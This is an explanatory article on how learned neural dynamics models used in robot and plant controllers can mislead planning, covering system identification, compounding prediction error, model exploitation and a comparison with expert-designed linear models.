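# Safety risks of learned neural dynamics models in robotics and control

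## What a dynamics model is and how a controller uses it

A dynamics model predicts a system's next state from its current state and the command it receives. Many controllers in robots, cars, aircraft and chemical plants use such a model to compare the predicted results of several possible commands, then send the machine the best one. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the model by hand, often from the laws of mechanics, and measured a few constants to complete it. In a neural dynamics model, a neural network makes all or part of the prediction. The network is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match recorded data. Neural models raise a safety concern because a controller with a wrong model can send wrong commands, and engineers find it harder to tell in advance where a network will be wrong than where a hand-written model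 will be.

### A pendulum with a motor

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is enough to fix the vocabulary. Its state is the set of numbers needed now to predict what comes next: the angle $\theta$, measured from hanging straight down, and the angular velocity $\omega$. Its input is the torque $u$ that the motor applies. For a weight of mass $m$ on a light rod of length $l$, with friction coefficient $b$ at the pivot and gravitational acceleration $g$, Newton's law gives

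$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - \frac{b}{ml^2}\,\omega + \frac{1}{ml^2}\,u,$$

where a dot means rate of change. Digital controllers work in ticks. If a tick lasts $h$ seconds, the simplest conversion multiplies each rate by $h$ and adds the result to the present value, so that $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + h\omega_k$, and likewise for $\omega$. Any model of this kind has the form $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, with $x$ for the state and $k$ for the tick. The function $f$ is the dynamics model. The controller, or policy, is a second function that goes from state to input, $u_k = \pi(x_k)$, and the two joined together form a closed loop.

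An engineer who wants $f$ for a real pendulum measures the rod with a ruler, drives the motor with varied torques and logs angle, velocity and torque at every tick. The unknown constants $b/ml^2$ and $1/ml^2$ each multiply a logged quantity, so ordinary least squares finds both in one calculation. The second gives the mass, and the first then gives the friction. If the log contains the motor's voltage instead of its torque, the motor's electrical constants mix with the mechanical ones. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, give the example of an electric motor, where data on voltage and shaft angle determine only certain combinations of the physical constants. These combinations are enough for prediction, but the mass can't be calculated from them.

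A programmer can train a neural network on the same log. The programmer cuts it into examples, each with a state, an input and the state that followed, and training adjusts the weights until the network's prediction of the next state is close to the recorded one on average. *Constructing Neural Network-Based Models for Simulating Dynamical Systems* (Legaard, Schranz and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated pendulum with no friction and no motor. The network has eight hidden layers of 32 units, or about 7,500 weights, while the equation it replaces has a single constant, $g/l$.

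### System identification

Both procedures are forms of system identification, which means building models of dynamic systems from measured inputs and outputs. Lotfi Zadeh coined the term in the late 1950s, according to *Deep networks for system identification* (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, 2023). The engineer starts by choosing a test input, which determines what can be learned from the data. For example, a pendulum that hangs still gives no information about its friction, so the engineer has to shake it. Schoukens and Ljung recommend a multisine, a sum of sine waves with random phases, whose frequencies and amplitude cover the range that matters in use.

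Next comes the model structure, the family of candidate functions $f_p$, where $p$ stands for the adjustable numbers: two constants in the engineer's pendulum, thousands of weights in the network. A fitting criterion then picks one member of the family, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over the $N$ logged transitions:

$$\hat p = \arg\min_p \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left\| x_{k+1} - f_p(x_k, u_k) \right\|^2 .$$

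Adding parameters to a model family never worsens its best fit to the logged data, because the larger family contains the smaller one. Past some point, though, the extra parameters fit noise. This overfitting harms predictions on new data. However, Pillonetto and colleagues note that some very large networks fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict new data well.

The last step is validation, in which the engineer tests the model on data that was not used to fit it. If the model fails, the engineer changes its structure or runs a better experiment. Choosing validation data is difficult because two inputs with similar maximum amplitude and power spectrum can still drive a system into different states. Schoukens and Ljung used a random multisine to fit a model to an electronic circuit that mimics a weight on a stiffening spring. They then tested the model on a sine wave of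 slowly changing frequency, which almost matched the multisine on both measures. But the sine wave passed through the circuit's resonance, which made the output swing much further than before, and the model's errors grew large in the states that the multisine had never reached.

A data set's coverage is how well it represents the states and commands that will occur in use. System identification engineers design experiments to obtain good coverage. Pillonetto and colleagues observe that in deep learning, data sets often exist before modelling starts, and experiment design is usually not part of the procedure. The coverage of a robot's data set then depends on what the robot happened to be doing during logging.

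### One-step error and simulation error

A model can score well or badly on the same data depending on how it is run. One-step error is the error in predicting the next state from the true current state. Simulation error is the error when the model runs on its own predictions over many steps. Suppose a quantity grows by $u + C$ at each step and the model leaves out the constant $C$. If the model gets a fresh measurement at every step, its error is always $C$. If it runs on its own predictions, its error is $Ct$ after $t$ steps, and in other systems errors can grow faster.

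In practice, a model's simulation error can be much larger than its one-step error. Schoukens and Ljung report results for a laboratory rig in which a pump feeds an upper water tank that drains into a lower one. A black-box model (a Gaussian process, which is a flexible curve-fitter but not a neural network) had a one-step error of 0.057 percent and a simulation error of 4.62 percent, about eighty times as much. Legaard and colleagues saw something similar with their pendulum. They trained the network on 100 single steps and then ran it in simulation from new starting points. It followed the true motion for the first few steps but soon diverged. A variant that predicted the change in the state, which the program then added to the present state, stayed much closer. They plot one trajectory for each version, so this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that two networks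 with the same training criterion can differ greatly in simulation. A low one-step error, the figure that training most often minimises, is therefore weak evidence that a model will predict accurately many steps ahead.

### From physical equations to pure networks

Schoukens and Ljung classify models by shade, from white to black, according to how much of their structure comes from physics. A snow-white model consists of physical equations with every constant known. An off-white model has the equations but leaves a few constants to be fitted, like the engineer's pendulum. In the several shades of grey, physics suggests only part of the structure, and black-box models assume nothing about the mechanism. "Expert-designed model" here means one whose structure an engineer chose from physics or identification theory, with a small number of fitted parameters.

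Simple physical reasoning can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In one example, a simple linear model of a buffer vessel in a Swedish pulp factory reproduced 21.1 percent of the variation in the output. The time that pulp spends in the vessel depends on volume divided by flow, and the factory already measured both level and flow. When time was measured on that scale instead of in clock hours, the same kind of linear model reproduced 60.4 percent of the variation.

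Much current work sits in the middle of the scale. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general case as a sum,

$$\hat f(x,u) = \hat f_n(x,u) + \hat f_l(x,u),$$

with a nominal part $\hat f_n$ from prior knowledge and a part $\hat f_l$ learned from data. Setting $\hat f_n$ to zero gives the pure network. There are other ways to divide the labour. *Beyond Constant Parameters* (2025) keeps a simpler base model and has a network predict how that model's parameters will change over the next stretch of time, a method its authors tried on small autonomous race cars. *DART* (2026), on a two-armed robot that moves objects on a tray, compares three models inside one controller: pure physics, physics with a fitted linear correction, and physics whose parameters a learning algorithm estimates. Some networks also have physical laws such as energy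 conservation built into their structure.

Among black-box models, the simplest networks take a measured state and predict the next one. Recurrent networks keep an internal memory between time steps, which helps when the sensors do not measure the whole state. Latent models compress a rich observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers and predict how that list will change. Video world models predict future images directly. "World model" is a loose term for a neural dynamics model, often a latent or video model, used for planning, training or testing.

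### Why engineers want networks

Schoukens and Ljung say that industry strongly prefers physical models, but that these can be very expensive to build and hard to run in real time. Even a simple pendulum model leaves out effects such as bending in the rod and friction at the pivot. Legaard and colleagues point out that adding each effect takes time and makes the equations harder to interpret, with no guarantee that every effect has been included.

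Contact is probably the strongest case for a learned model. When a foot lands or a gripper closes, forces jump within a fraction of a second, and a robot with many joints may make contact in many places at once. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls hand-derived models intractable for such machines and gives two alternatives, a general physics simulator or a model learned from data. Soft and flexible bodies pose a related problem because describing their shape takes many numbers. Tensegrity robots, built from rigid struts held in a web of cables, are an intermediate case. *Model Predictive Control of Tensegrity Robots via Contact-Aware Graph Neural Dynamics Model* (2026) reports that accurate models of them remain hard to obtain, and uses a learned one instead. Air flowing around a drone close to the ground and a tyre near the limit of its grip are also hard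 to model. The physics is understood, but the forces depend on so many local conditions that a compact formula captures them only roughly.

Networks suit these problems because, given enough units, they can approximate almost any continuous function, and they are quick to evaluate once trained. Contact is still difficult to handle. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) notes that networks often reproduce the abrupt transitions of real contact forces, which a planner then has difficulty optimising through. Training data is also slow to collect. Bagge Carlson (2018) points out in *Machine Learning and System Identification for Estimation in Physical Systems* that an online search returns thousands of pictures in seconds, while one example of a robot task requires someone to operate a robot in real time.

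### Three uses of a model

The most direct use is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans with the model while the machine runs. At each tick it measures the state $x$, then searches for the sequence of inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that solves

$$\min \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} c(\hat x_i, u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat x_0 = x,\quad \hat x_{i+1} = f(\hat x_i, u_i),\quad g(\hat x_i, u_i) \le 0 .$$

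The cost $c$ expresses the task, $g$ expresses limits such as a maximum angle, and $T$ is the number of steps planned ahead. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the controller applies only the first input, then measures again and solves a new problem. Some versions sample many candidate input sequences, run them through the model, and favour those with low cost. Each new measurement discards the errors that have built up so far, so the simulation error over $T$ steps is the one that matters for MPC.

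Replanning corrects many mistakes, but some are discovered too late to correct. Suppose the motorised arm is moving towards a barrier at 2 radians per second, and ignore gravity. The model predicts that full braking torque slows the arm by 4 radians per second every second, so the arm needs half a radian to stop, and the planner starts to brake half a radian from the barrier. In fact, full braking slows the arm by only 3 radians per second every second. The next measurement shows the arm moving too fast, but the motor is already braking as hard as it can, and the arm hits the barrier at 1 radian per second. The search for a plan can also cause problems, because the planner looks for the plan that scores best under the model, and a plan may score well simply because the model is wrong about it. This is called model exploitation.

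Engineers can also use a model to train a controller offline. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error, and the trials can take place inside the model instead of on the machine. *Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) describes several learned models of robots built for planning or for this kind of training. The finished policy may run without any model. If the training model overestimated how well the brakes work, the policy will brake late on every fast approach until someone retrains it.

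The remaining use is testing, in which an engineer runs a finished controller against the model to see how it behaves in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Here the wrong prediction makes a bad controller look good. The late-braking policy stops in front of the simulated barrier, so the engineer approves it, and it gives the wrong command later, on the real machine. Testing also relies on the model for longer than the other uses do, because no measurement from the real machine corrects a simulated run.

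### Safety-critical functions, interpretability and operating domains

A function is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. This depends on the task rather than the model, since the same network might steer a toy or a lorry. Control engineers usually express safety as limits on states and inputs that must hold at all times, and Schoellig and colleagues stress that respecting the limits now is not enough. The arm a quarter of a radian from the barrier is still within its limits, but no available command can stop it from reaching the barrier. A safe controller has to keep the machine within a set of states from which it can always continue safely, and it needs a sufficiently accurate model to determine where that set ends.

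Interpretability is the degree to which a person can tell what relation a model has learned and why it predicts as it does. If the fitted friction of the pendulum is negative, an engineer can see that something has gone wrong, but they can't check a single weight in a network this way. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that people cannot readily foresee how black-box models will fail, and that when a controller built on one misbehaves, the cause is often unclear, so the designer has to work by trial and error. Physical parameters can mislead too, because they do not necessarily measure the quantities they are named after. On the water-tank rig, modellers added two terms for losses in the flow, and the simulation error on test data fell from 5.93 to 1.78 percent. This was far more than such losses could explain, because the new terms were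 also compensating for other faults in the model.

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions within which a system has been shown to be safe. For a pendulum, this might include the largest angle and torque, the weights the pendulum may carry and the temperatures at which it may run. Bagge Carlson found that in some industrial robots, the friction in a joint varies with the joint's angle and with the heat that the friction generates. A model fitted to a cold robot in the morning can therefore be wrong by the afternoon, even if every angle and torque stays within the range of the training data.

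## Mathematical results on prediction error and planning

### How prediction errors compound

How far a model's simulation error can exceed its one-step error depends on how strongly the system magnifies small differences. Two pendulums released a degree apart near the hanging position stay close together, but two released a degree apart near the upright position may fall to opposite sides. The Lipschitz constant measures this magnification. For a rule $f$ that takes a state and an input to the next state, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

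$$\| f(x,u) - f(y,u) \| \le L \, \| x - y \|$$

for all states $x$ and $y$ and every input $u$. If $L = 1.1$, one step can widen the distance between two states by at most 10 percent. If $L = 0.9$, every step shrinks the distance by at least 10 percent.

Suppose that a model $f$ and a real machine with true rule $F$ start in the same state and receive the same inputs. Let $E_k$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat x_k$ and the real state $x_k$ after $k$ steps, and assume that the model's one-step error never exceeds $e$. From the second step on, the model makes a fresh error and also starts from a state that is already wrong. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), a paper on planning with latent models, separates the two effects with a standard argument. It compares both outcomes with $f(x_k,u_k)$, the prediction that the model would make from the real state:

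$$E_{k+1} \le \| f(\hat x_k,u_k) - f(x_k,u_k) \| + \| f(x_k,u_k) - F(x_k,u_k) \| \le L E_k + e .$$

Since $E_0 = 0$, repeating this $H$ times gives

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} .$$

When $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $eH$. For $e = 0.01$ the bound takes these values:

| Steps $H$ | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
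| 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones are added and the total never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, but when $L$ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. An uncontrolled one-metre pendulum near the upright position roughly matches the right-hand column, because gravity makes a small error in its angle grow by about 10 percent every 0.03 seconds. After fifty such steps, or 1.5 seconds, the bound is 11.6 radians, which is almost two full turns and so gives no information about where the pendulum is.

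Real errors are often well below the bound because they partly cancel. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version that also covers random systems, in which $L$ is the smaller of the model's and the machine's Lipschitz constants. It also shows that the error equals the bound for some linear systems, so lowering the bound requires further assumptions.

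The choice of constant affects where the model has to be accurate. In the derivation above, $L$ is the model's constant, and the fresh error counts only at states the machine visits. If $L$ is the machine's constant instead, the fresh error counts at states the model predicts, some of which may be impossible, such as a joint bent past its stop. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls these "fake" inputs and attributes much of the failure of long predictions to them, because the training data has no examples of them.

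A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a programmer can keep it small by limiting each layer's constant. This helps only if the machine's true dynamics also have a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose two states start one unit apart, and in one step the true dynamics increase that distance by 10 percent while a model limited to $L = 0.9$ reduces it by 10 percent. The resulting distances differ by 0.2, so the model's one-step error must be at least 0.1 for at least one of the states. In an idealised collision, an arbitrarily small difference in position decides whether a foot hits a step or clears it, so the true dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound does not apply.

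Feedback can limit the growth of prediction error. The derivation stays valid if the same policy chooses the inputs in both the model and the machine, and $L$ then describes the closed loop. A controller that balances the pendulum pulls nearby states together, which can bring $L$ below 1 even though the pendulum alone is unstable. This is one reason crude models often work well inside good controllers. Feedback does not help during a plan that fixes its inputs in advance, as most MPC plans do between measurements.

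### Predicting many steps at once

A model can avoid using its own predictions as inputs if a separate function predicts each future step directly from the present state and the planned inputs. Asadi and colleagues bounded the error in a policy's predicted total reward for both this direct model and a one-step model. Over $H$ steps, the term they expect to be larger grows with $H(H-1)/2$ for the one-step model but only with $H-1$ for the direct model, which gives factors of 1,225 and 49 at 50 steps. Another term, which they expect to be smaller, grows quadratically for both. The direct model also requires training $H$ functions instead of one.

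Whether a direct multi-step model is worth using instead of a one-step model depends on whether the model family contains the true system. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for linear systems. When the sensors measure the whole state and the family is correct, the one-step model has the lowest error once data are plentiful. Both models' errors fall in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ samples, but the direct model has more parameters to estimate, and its error grows faster with the horizon. When the sensors miss part of the state and the modeller ignores this, for example by predicting a pendulum's motion from its angle without its velocity, the one-step model repeats the same mistake at every step. More data does not remove that bias, but the direct model can reduce it considerably.

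### What identification theory guarantees

The compounding bound applies in the same way to neural and expert-designed models. To use it, an engineer needs to know how small $e$ is, and an expert designing a model has theorems for bounding $e$ that a neural network's programmer lacks.

The central one concerns consistency. An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true parameter values as the number of samples grows without limit. Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *A critical look at deep neural network for dynamic system modeling*, give the conditions for the prediction error method, which chooses the parameters with the smallest squared one-step errors:

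- The true system lies in the model set, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces it exactly.
- The parameters are identifiable, so that different settings produce different behaviour. The earlier example of a motor with only voltage and angle logged fails this test.
- The input is persistently exciting, which means varied enough for the data to tell the candidates apart.

If the noise is also Gaussian, the estimate reaches the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased method can achieve. These results are for infinite data. *Rate-Optimal Non-Asymptotics for the Quadratic Prediction Error Method* (2024) seeks finite-sample error bounds that match the classical rates up to constant factors. The extension to nonlinear systems keeps the main assumption. *Efficient identification of linear, parameter-varying, and nonlinear systems with noise models* (2025) proves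 consistency only when the true system is in the model set, and notes that the question of consistency cannot be posed otherwise.

With a finite log, noise moves the estimate away from the truth. For a linear system tested without feedback, the variance of the estimated response at frequency $\omega$ is approximately

$$\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{\Phi_v(\omega)}{\Phi_u(\omega)},$$

where $n$ is the model's order, which sets its number of parameters, $N$ is the number of samples, and $\Phi_v$ and $\Phi_u$ are the power of the disturbance and of the input at that frequency. Doubling the parameters doubles the variance, and doubling the data halves it. Where the input has almost no power, the variance is enormous however long the log, which is the mathematical reason for designing the test input.

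Zhou and Zhu use this formula to estimate how much more data a neural network needs than a linear model. A standard linear model of a second-order system has 8 parameters. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, has 4,256 with 32 hidden units, so by this formula it would need about 500 times as much data for the same variance. Across the system orders and network sizes they consider, the factor ranges from ten to ten thousand. They present these estimates as a heuristic, since no such formula exists for neural networks.

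The number of weights alone doesn't determine how much variance adds to a model's prediction error. In *Perspectives on System Identification*, Ljung gives a classical estimate that a model with $d$ parameters, fitted to $N$ samples, has a squared error on new data about $(1 + d/N)/(1 - d/N)$ times that on the fitting data. With 100,000 samples, the error on new data is 0.004 percent higher for two parameters and 16 percent higher for 7,500, the approximate size of the pendulum network described earlier. With 10,000 samples, the 7,500-parameter model's error would be seven times as large on new data. If training penalises large parameter values, an effective number of parameters, which can be much smaller, replaces $d$. This fits the observation by Pillonetto and colleagues that some very large networks predict new data well. Flexibility therefore does add variance, but the increase may be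 acceptable when the log is long and varied.

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem shows that neural networks, even with a single hidden layer, can approximate almost any continuous function, but only on a bounded region. In system identification terms, the model set includes models arbitrarily close to the true system on that region.

Zhou and Zhu stress that this is "only an existence theorem". It establishes that some setting of the weights gives a good model, but not how to find that setting from data or whether training will approach it as data accumulate. It also does not constrain the network outside the bounded region. Two networks can agree to within 0.001 wherever the robot has been and differ wildly elsewhere, yet both satisfy the theorem, and the training data cannot show which is right. Zhou and Zhu suspect that the theorem has made control engineers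 too optimistic about neural networks.

Consistency theorems assume that the computer finds the best parameters, but in practice it may not. In tests Ljung reports on linear models with six physical parameters, searches from random starting values reached the best fit in 0 to 18 percent of attempts. Experts usually know roughly what a mass or friction coefficient should be, so they can start the search nearby, but a network's weights have no physical meaning to guide such a guess.

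### When the expert's model set is wrong too

Real machines rarely satisfy the first condition for consistency, because the model leaves out effects such as bending and heat-dependent friction. Ljung treats the "true" system as a convenient abstraction that is unrealistic in most cases. Schoukens and Ljung consider structural errors often unavoidable in models of nonlinear systems.

When no model in the set matches the true system, the estimate converges to the best available approximation for the inputs used in the experiment (Ljung, 2013, *System Identification Overview*). The choice of inputs can matter a great deal. Ljung's *Perspectives* gives the example of a system with input $u$ and output $u + 0.01u^3$, which has no memory and almost copies its input. For a certain bounded input, the best linear model of this system has memory and amplifies slow signals very strongly. An engineer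 who used that model for a different input would get badly wrong predictions, even though the system is nearly linear and the model is the optimal linear fit for the original input.

Structural errors also make uncertainty estimates unreliable, because the variance formula covers the scatter that noise causes around the best approximation and omits the distance from that approximation to the real machine. Schoukens and Ljung warn that no reliable theoretical bounds on the uncertainty exist in this case, and they advise repeating the experiment with different inputs to see how much the model changes. This empirical check works equally well for a neural network.

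The expert's guarantee is thus weaker in practice than on paper. The expert's model still has low variance, because it has few parameters, and some basis for extrapolation. Schoukens and Ljung advise against using a nonlinear model outside the range of its data unless physical insight indicates how the relation continues. For example, a sine term derived from physics keeps its form at untested angles, but a curve fitted only to data gives no reason to expect this. They describe a battery model built from cubic polynomials that was often stable on the data used to fit it but became unstable on new data, because polynomials tend to grow very fast outside the region they were fitted to. That model contained no neural network, so the danger applies to flexible fitted models in general.

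### Reversed rankings

A controller uses a model to choose between actions, and it can choose well with a model that predicts badly, as long as the model ranks the options correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, builds a definition of model exploitation on this idea. Let $J_f(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average if the model $f$ were true, and $J_F(\pi)$ the reward that it earns on the real machine. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

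$$J_f(\pi) > J_f(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_F(\pi') > J_F(\pi) .$$

The arm whose model overestimates its braking ability fits this definition. If the reward favours speed and penalises collisions, late braking earns more reward than early braking in the model but less on the real arm.

The paper proves that such a pair nearly always exists, which makes the model exploitable. The theorem requires the set of policies to contain some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. It doesn't apply if all policies earn the same reward, either under the model or in reality, or if the model ranks every pair of policies in the same order as their real rewards.

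The proof compares each policy's reward under the model with its real reward. At each policy, both rewards have a direction of steepest increase. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one reward and lowers the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along this line of change give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. The two rankings can therefore match only if the directions of steepest increase agree at every policy. Both rewards are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement throughout even a small region forces the two rankings to match everywhere.

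Limiting the planner to good policies does not help, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for policies that choose one action almost every time. The result is less clear for a finite set of policies, and the paper does not establish what conditions would rule out exploitation.

The theorem applies to every imperfect model that misranks any two policies, including the engineer's two-constant pendulum, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of model over another. The two policies in the proof may also differ negligibly in reward, and a planner will not necessarily pick the worse one. Still, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a planner's search can favour trajectories that would never succeed in reality. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens.

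### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable, the same paper examines when large ones are too. It calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that the predicted return of $\pi$ is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than that of $\pi'$, but its actual return is more than $\varepsilon$ lower. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so $\varepsilon = 1$ means tolerating a reversal worth the maximum reward for one step.

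The other quantity is $\delta$, the model's worst one-step error measured in probability. For a given state and action, the model and the machine each have a probability distribution over the possible next states. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, and $\delta$ is the largest such distance over all states and actions. If a robot falls with probability 0.03 after some action and the model predicts 0.02, the discrepancy there is 0.01.

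The planning horizon enters through a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$. The theorem guarantees that no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists, in any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2} .$$

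For $\varepsilon = 1$ this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with $\delta = 0.01$ has a safe horizon of 11 steps, and one with $\delta = 0.001$ has about 33, so reducing $\delta$ tenfold only roughly triples the horizon. A horizon of 1,000 steps would require $\delta$ to be about one in a million.

The result rests on a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, for how far a policy's predicted reward can lie from its real reward. Older proofs added up to $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeded all the probability there was. With a horizon of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.01$, the old bound on the reward error is 9,990, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr tracked the probability that the model still has in the right place, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$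 steps. Their bound for a horizon of $h$ is

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta},$$

or about 909 in the same example. The rest is short. If the model and reality disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, the errors in the two predicted rewards add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so $B$ must be larger than $\varepsilon$. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

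A small example shows that no better formula is possible from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone. A robot earns 1 for each step it stays standing and nothing after it falls. Action A never causes a fall and action B causes one with probability $\delta$ at each step, but the model has the two swapped. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 11, always choosing A actually earns 11 and always choosing B earns 10, while the model predicts the reverse. The gap is exactly 1, and it would be larger with any longer horizon.

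The example also shows that "safe" has a narrow meaning here. At 11 steps the model counts as free of reversals above $\varepsilon = 1$, yet a planner that uses it will choose B, which gives the robot about a 10 percent chance of falling over those 11 steps. The theorem limits lost reward, so it keeps a machine within its limits only if the reward penalizes each violation heavily. Rescaling a large penalty to fit the range from 0 to 1 requires a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

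### Applying the bounds to a real machine

These bounds describe the worst model and the worst pair of policies that fit the given numbers, and a particular model may behave far better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the bound with the largest actual reversal on small three-state examples with a horizon of 10, using policies that vary in a single number. For one model with $\delta = 0.81$, the largest reversal is 0.66 and the bound is 8.79. For another with $\delta = 0.14$, there is no reversal, but the bound is 5.58. The theorem can therefore show that a model is good enough, but a model that fails its test may also be good enough.

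The safe-horizon theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas a joint angle varies continuously. The paper leaves the continuous case to future work, and extending the theorem to it is awkward because the theorem measures error by total variation distance. As Asadi, Misra and Littman point out, this distance is 1 whenever two predictions do not overlap, however close together they are. If a noiseless arm moves to 30.01 degrees and the model predicts exactly 30, then $\delta = 1$ and the formula allows a horizon of two steps. Asadi, Misra and Littman's own bound uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other, which here is only 0.01 degrees. However, their bound requires a Lipschitz constant.

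The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows $\delta$, or the $e$ of the compounding bound, for a real machine. Both are maxima over every relevant state and command, but a test log gives errors only at the states the machine visited. Measuring the error for even one state and command can take many trials. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will never fall when given a particular command in a particular state. To be 95 percent confident that the true probability of a fall is below 0.001, an engineer would have to repeat that command from that state about 3,000 times without a fall.

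## Simulated and benchmark comparisons with expert-designed models

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the equations of the plant (the system to be modelled) and so knows its true behaviour for every state and input. They can fit an expert-designed model and a neural network to the same data and compare both with that behaviour. Recordings from real hardware allow a similar comparison, but only along the recorded runs, so nobody can measure a model's worst-case error on a real machine.

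### A linear plant and a network that contains it

Zhou and Zhu chose one of the simplest plants there is, a linear system whose output depends on its last two outputs and on the input:

$$y_k = 1.963\,y_{k-1} - 0.965\,y_{k-2} + 0.0115\,u_k + 0.00639\,u_{k-1} .$$

When the input steps from zero to a constant value, the output overshoots and then settles at about nine times that value.

Their network was a cascade network, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. With one hidden layer, its prediction is a linear function of recent outputs and inputs plus a weighted sum of hidden units. Zhou and Zhu used four hidden units, each of which outputs its argument if positive and zero otherwise. If the weights on these units are zero, the linear part can reproduce the plant exactly, so the model set contains the true system.

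Zhou and Zhu trained the network to predict one step ahead on 50,000 noise-free samples. The input jumped at random between +1 and −1, every 20 samples on average. More data did not change the outcome. They then tested the network on the same kind of input at other amplitudes. The table gives the relative error in percent, which compares the variation in the error with the variation in the output:

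| Input amplitude | One step | 20 steps | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.018 | 5.73 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| 5 | 0.000000001 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 |

An engineer who checked only the one-step error at amplitude 0.2 would have approved the model, but its simulation error was more than five million times as large. Much of this growth comes from the plant's equation, whose two output coefficients sum to 0.998. A constant one-step error $c$ therefore grows in simulation to $c/(1-0.998) = 500c$.

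The response to a step shows the fault more clearly. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, so the response divided by the input's amplitude is always the same curve. The network produced a different curve for each amplitude. Zhou and Zhu scored each curve by its fit to the true one, where 100 percent is a perfect match and 0 percent is roughly as bad as a flat line. They also repeated the training with other inputs:

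| Training input | Step of 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, −1 or +1 | 50.6 | 86.0 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 89.1 |
| Binary, −2 or +2 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 86.0 | 99.8 | 91.9 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.33 | 83.8 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| Uniform, −1 to 1 | 80.3 | 95.0 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 81.6 |

With a binary input, the network always fits best at the training amplitude. The data contain only two input values, and any curve that passes through the right points at those values fits perfectly. Two points determine a line, so these data are enough for a linear model, but a network can also fit them with a curve that is wrong at other amplitudes. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation. In similar noise-free runs, the linear part of the network recovered the output coefficients, 1.963 and −0.965, but its input coefficients averaged 0.0008 and 0.0005 instead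 of 0.0115 and 0.00639. The hidden units supplied the rest of the input's effect, and did so correctly only at +1 and −1.

The uniform input covers every value between −1 and 1, and the fits were more even, but none exceeded 95 percent. Imperfect training probably explains part of the remaining error. Zhou and Zhu report mean squared one-step errors below $10^{-6}$ on the training data. A constant error of 0.001 per step, which corresponds to a mean squared error of $10^{-6}$, would grow to 0.5 in simulation, or about 6 percent of the plant's final response to a step of 1 and 28 percent of its response to a step of 0.2.

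### Noise, extra layers and a nonlinear plant

Zhou and Zhu next added noise and compared the network with a Box-Jenkins model, a standard linear model with one equation for the plant and another for the disturbance. They ran 100 simulations of 10,000 samples at each noise level. With noise at 5 percent of the signal, the average fit of the step response was 95.7 percent for the Box-Jenkins model. For the network, it was 90.5 percent at amplitude 1 and 40.8 percent at amplitude 0.2. With noise at 40 percent, the Box-Jenkins model's fit fell to 86.6 percent, and the network's fell to 76.5 percent at amplitude 1 and 27.4 percent at amplitude 0.2.

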